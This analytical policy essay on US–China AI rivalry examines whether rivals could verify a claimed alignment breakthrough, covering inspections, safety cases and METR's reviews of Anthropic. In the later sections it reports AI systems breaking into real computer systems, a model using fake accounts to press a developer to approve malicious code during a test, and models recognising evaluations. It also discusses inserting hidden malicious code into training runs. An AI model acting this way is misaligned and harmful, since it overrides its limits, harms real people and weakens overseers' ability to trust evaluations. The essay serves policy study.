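David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026), meaning that established companies seek regulation for their own benefit, for example to impose costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. Karpf, by contrast, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

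Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times see both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as attempts to contain China and preserve American dominance (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

These objections make a company's call for restraint weak evidence that it fears its models. They do not show that the danger is unreal, and a company can both fear its models and profit from a slowdown. Actions that go against a company's own interests are better evidence, and so far that evidence is mixed. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. On the same day, according to Basu, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent. Anthropic accepted a real disadvantage by committing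 to embedded evaluators, who may report unwelcome findings, but Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

Sacks's charge also doesn't explain the July letter well. Many of its signatories were researchers who don't set their companies' strategy, and slower progress could reduce the value of any shares they own. Sincere fear seems the simplest explanation for why most of them signed.

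### What restrains Washington

The American government's main response to the year's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Trump described the one-page document as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for future laws. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the commitments are voluntary.

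The government later set deadlines for the accord. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps could make companies more careful, but none limits how fast they may develop AI. Judging by Gan's race model, audits without a common speed limit would not stop the race. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

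Senior US officials mostly talk about winning. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. *MAD problem*, a magazine article on AI diplomacy, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling the Wall Street Journal in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Qi's article, citing Reuters, reports two statements from September. Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that America must stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would hand China the competitive edge and that companies could regulate themselves.

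The administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, does support research on controlling AI. It treats better control as a way to use AI more widely, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The company frameworks also tie wider use to better control, but the plan sets no threshold at which the government would hold back. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says the plan also condemns attempts at international AI governance as "anti-American" obstacles.

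The government even seems to have punished restraint. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal), by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while the armed forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran.

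Segal also explains why Washington might be slow to form its own view of a breakthrough. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The companies understand the technology better than the regulators, who may not see a dramatic advance coming. An American president's confidence that AI can be controlled would therefore probably come from a company, much as Reagan's advisers depended on the weapons laboratories for their view of the X-ray laser.

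### What restrains Beijing

Chinese officials speak more often about keeping AI under control. Xi Jinping said during his September 2026 visit to Washington that the technology must develop under human control, and a national AI safety framework from September 2025 lists preventing loss of control among its principles. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden also affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That is the clearest limit the two governments have accepted on grounds of control, though it required little change from either, since neither had announced plans to let AI make that decision.

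China may be holding back from a sprint for reasons other than fear. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a government that sees AI as a driver of "comprehensive national power" and gives priority to applying it in factories, consumer products, surveillance and the armed forces. The Atlantic Council is an American think tank, so this is an outsider's reading, but it fits the view mentioned earlier that many influential Chinese doubt superintelligence is near. A government can pursue these uses of AI energetically without deciding whether a recursion is safe.

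China also has less computing power. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025 and China had about 15 percent. The United States is using export controls to try to preserve that gap. If Beijing is holding back partly because it lacks chips, a new alignment method would not make a Chinese sprint much easier.

Chinese distrust of American talk of AI safety is another obstacle. According to *MAD problem*, some in China suspect that American companies use safety to control AI's development, and that requests to share safety data are a ruse to get Chinese secrets. The article also cites Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, who thinks Chinese strategists tend to distrust deals with a country that is ahead of them in technology. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on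 China in the nineteenth century have made officials more wary. The Union of Concerned Scientists is more hopeful and thinks Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned when it serves China's interests.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi planned to discuss how to manage AI risks for the first time at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?* (2026). Before they met again in September, few observers expected much. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders seemed uninterested in a slowdown, despite appeals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at the Center for European Policy Analysis, also predicted little agreement. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*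 (2026) was slightly more open and did not rule out that they would.

The sceptics were mostly right. There was no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*, and neither leader promised to slow anything. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House used nearly identical words.

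The channel could still be useful because a government that lost control of a system could warn its rival before the rival mistook the damage for an attack. Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents. But by mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

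The agreement suggests that both governments take accidents seriously enough to talk about them, which requires much less fear than holding back a project would. American analysts often share their government's emphasis on relative power. For example, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI develops.

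### How much restraint there is to unravel

The table lists the main restraints as of early December 2026 and gives a rough judgement of how a belief in control would affect each.

| Restraint | Does it slow development? | Would a belief in control weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Sometimes, for weeks or months | Yes, by design |
| White House Accord | Not directly | Hardly, because it sets no limit on speed |
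| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Perhaps, if officials saw less need to talk |
| American chip controls | Yes, in China | No |
| China's priority on applying AI | Perhaps | Only if Beijing also came to think superintelligence was near and decisive |
| Amodei's proposed law | It would, if Congress passed it | Yes, because its purpose is to buy time for alignment |

Fear of AI does little to restrain governments, so greater confidence in alignment would remove little restraint. The US government is not running a state-led sprint, but officials' statements suggest this is because they trust private companies to win, not because they fear the result. The Chinese government uses more cautious language, but its chip shortage and different priorities could explain most of its conduct.

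Companies' confidence in control clearly affects particular decisions, such as when to release a model or resume training, but competition seems to set the overall pace. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the rise in fear during 2026, when development did not visibly slow. Training resumed, and Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November.

A fall in fear could change more than a rise does, because competition pushes companies to go faster in both cases. Rivals' progress discourages a company from slowing down when it becomes more frightened, and encourages it to use any freedom it gains when it becomes less frightened. A company already running at full speed has little room to go faster, except at the stages where people still insist on checking the work of AI researchers. Amodei's speed limit concerns those stages, which are the last ones before a full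 recursion.

A perceived breakthrough might therefore do most of its damage by preventing new restraints from being adopted. The case for pacing depends on the claim that alignment research needs more time. If a company announced a convincing solution while Congress was considering a limit on the speed of AI development, Sacks and Johnson would have a much stronger argument against it than the charge of regulatory capture, and many of the people who signed the July letter might agree with them.

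## Whether rivals could check or dispute a claim of control

If an American company announced that it had solved alignment, Chinese officials would want to know whether the claim was true and whether the American government would turn a controllable superintelligence against China. They would also want to know whether the American government believed the claim, since that belief could prompt a sprint. American officials would ask the same questions about a Chinese announcement.

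A government can believe a false claim of control or doubt a true one. Even a true claim may not reassure it, because a perfectly obedient system is a greater threat if its operators are hostile.

| What the rival wants to know | What would bear on it | Why it settles little |
|---|---|---|
| Does the leader believe it has control? | Computing power moving into automated AI research, fewer human checks on that research, hardened data centres, withdrawal from talks | A state that was merely afraid of losing the race might do the same things |
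| Does it really have control? | Results that outsiders can repeat, audits with known miss rates, records of incidents, access to the system | Good behaviour in today's systems may not carry over to much stronger ones |
| Would it use the system against the rival? | Who gives the orders, what the system's written rules forbid, whether the operators can rewrite those rules | The operators can change their minds after they have won |

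A belief is the easiest of these to detect, because it affects others only when a government acts on it. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's power supply, but they have no comparable way to measure confidence or alignment. Rivals could learn almost nothing about the leader's intentions from technical evidence of alignment. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

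### What outsiders can see

MAIM works only if states can tell when a rival's project is becoming dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that they often could not. Computing power, chips and data centres are visible but unreliable signs of progress, because advances also come from new algorithms and architectures and from more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that outpace intelligence gathering, and to be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology, so closer monitoring could raise tensions.

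An alignment breakthrough could be even harder to detect than DeepSeek's advance. It might be a better training method that required no new chips or buildings, so satellite images would show the same data centre before and after.

Arnold describes two mistakes a watching state could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was sprinting, or it might miss a new model architecture and be too late to respond. A claimed breakthrough changes how likely each mistake is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 5 percent chance that its rival is secretly running an intelligence recursion. Its spies would raise an alarm in 80 percent of cases where there was one, and in 10 percent of cases where there was not. If they raise an alarm:

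chance of a recursion = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

A government that attacked on this evidence would hit a harmless project about seven times out of ten. If a claimed breakthrough had already raised its estimate of the chance of a recursion from 5 to 40 percent, the same alarm would raise it to 84 percent. If its spies found nothing, the estimate would fall to 13 percent, still well above the original 5 percent. So a claimed breakthrough could bring a government closer to an attack even if its spies found nothing new.

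Hendrycks and Khoja blame both poor visibility and the danger of war on the race, not on MAIM. They add that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but a government deciding whether to attack would face poor visibility whatever its cause, and it would be less willing to wait for better evidence if it believed time was short.

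China could probably examine an American claim of control better than the United States could examine a Chinese one. Arnold thinks China can see into its rival's AI work more easily because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies must help their government whenever it asks and operate under close state surveillance. Outsiders can study the many models that Chinese companies release openly, but only after their release.

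### Inspectors and safety cases

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose checking where chips are and inspecting data centres. Inspections could show how much computing power a site has and perhaps what kind of work it does, but not whether a model trained there is aligned. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called research on such measures "early yet promising". Nothing the United States and China announced a year later gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

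Another idea is to send in an AI inspector that reads the code and activity logs at a rival's site and reports only whether it found a violation, so the host would keep its secrets. Arnold objects that such tools don't exist and might not exist until progress towards superintelligence has passed the critical point. Both governments would also have to trust that the inspector does what its designers intended, which is the same kind of question they disagree about. This is less of a problem if the inspector is a weak AI with a narrow job, such as searching logs for a forbidden kind of training run. An AI inspector therefore seems much better suited to enforcing a rule about conduct than to judging whether a superintelligence is under control.

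Written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step, have advanced furthest. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early one, Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later face. They judged the risk from its models very low but not negligible. By the following summer, the company's safety cases had become much more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report's stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

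The evaluation group METR has also tried the approach on several competitors at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment is the closest thing so far to one inspector visiting rival projects, but all four companies are American and took part voluntarily.

The format of these documents is more developed than the science behind them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives her own views. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone discusses verification.

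### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best example of outsiders checking a developer's safety claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions.

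Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also persuaded them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

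This matters for a claim about superintelligence. Jurkovic and colleagues could argue that their model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, whether or not it was aligned. A government planning a sprint would be trying to build a powerful system, so it would have to rely on alignment and safeguards, the parts of the argument that persuaded the reviewers least.

In a spring review of a different danger, METR (2026) similarly agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. A survey of employees used too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on its tests of the model and partly on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In another review that spring, METR (2026) disagreed with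 Anthropic mainly about whether models' awareness of being tested weakened the company's alignment assessments.

More access did not resolve every disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In November, after seeing a private version of the August report and extensive other data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic disagreed, even though the two organizations had much of the same information.

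Outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. After its models broke into real computer systems, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A developer's sincere claims about what its models have done can therefore be wrong.

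Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, a shared workplace, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw any authority it gives METR. According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, but it kept the right to remove confidential information from METR's November publications. These terms might satisfy an American regulator, but Beijing would have little reason to trust an American non-profit that depended on an American company's goodwill.

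### What a hostile state could do

A hostile state would have far less evidence than a reviewer with the company's cooperation. It could read the public reports, test any released model, watch data centres from above and try to recruit insiders, but it could not put questions to the company. For one earlier review, described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages that it had kept out of the public version.

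A hostile state also could not treat a lack of reports as evidence, as METR partly did when it noted that nobody had reported the model automating a key field. If a secret project had done so, there would be no public reports either. The withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, so a foreign reader who saw only the public version would have been somewhat too reassured. A suspicious government would probably assume that the information it could not see was even worse, and might then give a sound safety case too little weight. Outside experts argued for more than a decade about the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, until Russia let them investigate at the site.

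A rival state could get around this problem by stealing a copy of the model and running its own tests. But the leader has every reason to prevent the theft, which would give the rival the model's capabilities as well as evidence about whether it can be controlled. Even then, the rival would have the same difficulty as the owner in judging how a more powerful successor would behave.

### The disclosure dilemma

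A leader that can control its AI and wants to prove it has to show that its method works on a very capable system, which reveals how capable that system is. A rival that thought it was six months behind might learn that it is two years behind and become more inclined to attack. The evidence may also contain research that would help the rival catch up.

Anthropic has already faced a commercial version of this choice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable, but the removal leaves readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR also reports that much of the missing evidence had several plausible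 interpretations, so outsiders cannot interpret it for themselves.

Publishing the method itself is riskier, because the rival could use it to improve its own AI and might stop fearing a recursion.

A rival gains from disputing a claim even when the claim is true. Public doubt could rally other governments against the leader and strengthen opponents of a sprint inside the leader's own country. Delaney describes a more direct method, in which China might insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The claim alone could stop the United States from trusting its models with sensitive military work. This sabotage would be cheap and would reduce the leader's confidence in its models without destroying a data centre. Overuse would weaken the tactic, however, because an American government that had heard many false warnings might ignore a real one.

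Both governments have reasons to mislead each other, so their concessions are better evidence than their statements. A leader could support its claim to be peaceful by admitting inspectors or accepting a limit on its own speed. A rival that really feared a catastrophe, and was not just trying to catch up, should be willing to halt its own project in return. Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept such limits too.

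### A limit on recursion, whatever anyone claims

Two governments might avoid arguing about alignment by agreeing not to start an intelligence recursion, even if one of them believes it has solved the control problem. Neither would have to prove that it can control its AI or accept the other's proof. Hendrycks and Khoja already name a recursion as their red line. They argue that if it turned out to be too close to superintelligence, the monitoring they propose could support an earlier line.

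Automated research is hard to monitor because it grows gradually. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November assessment put recent progress in capabilities at Anthropic at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. If investigators with access to the company's private data cannot tell a small acceleration from a tripling, foreign spies could hardly enforce a limit defined by speed. Rivals would probably detect any violation late, and late detection made cooperation harder in the formal race models.

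A rule about conduct would be easier to check. It could require people to approve each new generation of AI, or impose a waiting period like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested for American companies. A developer could still comply on paper by approving each generation without much thought. The rule would also be hardest to maintain just when it was needed, because a leading country that was sure of its control would think it was giving up victory for nothing. If that country was right, both countries would also miss out on real benefits. Even so, a rule about conduct seems the most promising of these proposals, because the two governments would not have to agree about alignment.

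### A standard of evidence agreed beforehand

The two governments could instead agree now on what a developer must show before anyone treats its AI as controllable. The best time to agree is before either has a claim to defend, while each might still end up asking the other for proof. A standard would also make it harder for the leader to relax the requirements after a good result, or for the rival to tighten them.

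Nobody yet knows enough to write a good test of control. Cotra thinks governments and companies lack a shared picture of the current risk and of what developers are doing about it. Developers would also be tempted to train for any fixed test. Thresholds can change too. Anthropic's August report lists a revised threshold for automated research among the changes to its safety policy, and METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold in force at the time. If a company and a sympathetic reviewer can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, two hostile governments probably would too.

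A standard would also serve the leader better than the rival. If the leader met it, the rival would lose its best objection to a sprint and still face domination. China would have little reason to agree to the standard unless the leader remained constrained after passing the test, for example by a joint project or continued limits on its speed.

### Sharing results and testing together

A leader that gave away its alignment method would let others check it by trying it. It would also make every project safer, including any that the leader did not know about. Cotra says that companies already learn from one another mainly through publication, and that people have tried to run a private programme for sharing evidence between them but this is very difficult in practice. If American companies struggle to share evidence privately, the American and Chinese governments would find it harder.

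A government might reasonably refuse to share a method that also improved its rival's AI. If it did offer the method, the rival might doubt the offer, as Gorbachev doubted Reagan's promise to share missile defences. Evidence of failure is easier to share, because describing how a control method broke down gives away less than describing one that worked. It is also more believable, because a state gains little by inventing its own failures. Sharing failures widely could correct a false breakthrough before a government acted on it, but it would not help a leading state whose breakthrough was real.

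Rivals who tested a model jointly would see the same behaviour, but they might still draw different conclusions from it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

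These were cooperative organisations in allied countries, and they still could not settle the question that a claim of control depends on. American and Chinese testers could also suspect each other of designing tests to produce the result they wanted. They might still do useful work on weaker models that both countries already have, comparing methods and measuring how often each one missed a planted fault. This would build some shared understanding without exposing either side's best system, but would not show whether the methods worked on that system.

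### Cooperation with sabotage in reserve

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the crisis game described earlier, published a plan in 2026 in which threats of sabotage back up cooperation between states. The plan is attractive because the threats would remain even if a perceived breakthrough removed a government's fear of its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

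Cooperation could in turn make the threats less dangerous. Inspections would reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the chance that an alarm is real from 30 to 81 percent, even before anyone has claimed a breakthrough. A government that could ask for an explanation would also have an alternative to ignoring an alarm or attacking.

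The case against the plan is that its threats would have to work in the worst conditions. A leader convinced it could control its AI might end inspections, harden its data centres and dare the rival to act, and the rival would have to decide quickly with little evidence. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so is tempted to attack first. Preparations for sabotage, such as breaking into a rival's networks, might also look like the start of an attack and destroy the trust that inspections depend on.

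If a rival threatened sabotage in response to any claim of a breakthrough, developers would have reason to hide good alignment results, and governments would learn less about which methods worked. If the threat were instead tied to a forbidden activity, such as starting a recursion or expelling inspectors, researchers would be free to publish. A confident leader could also keep its project by staying within the limit while it tried to persuade its rival.
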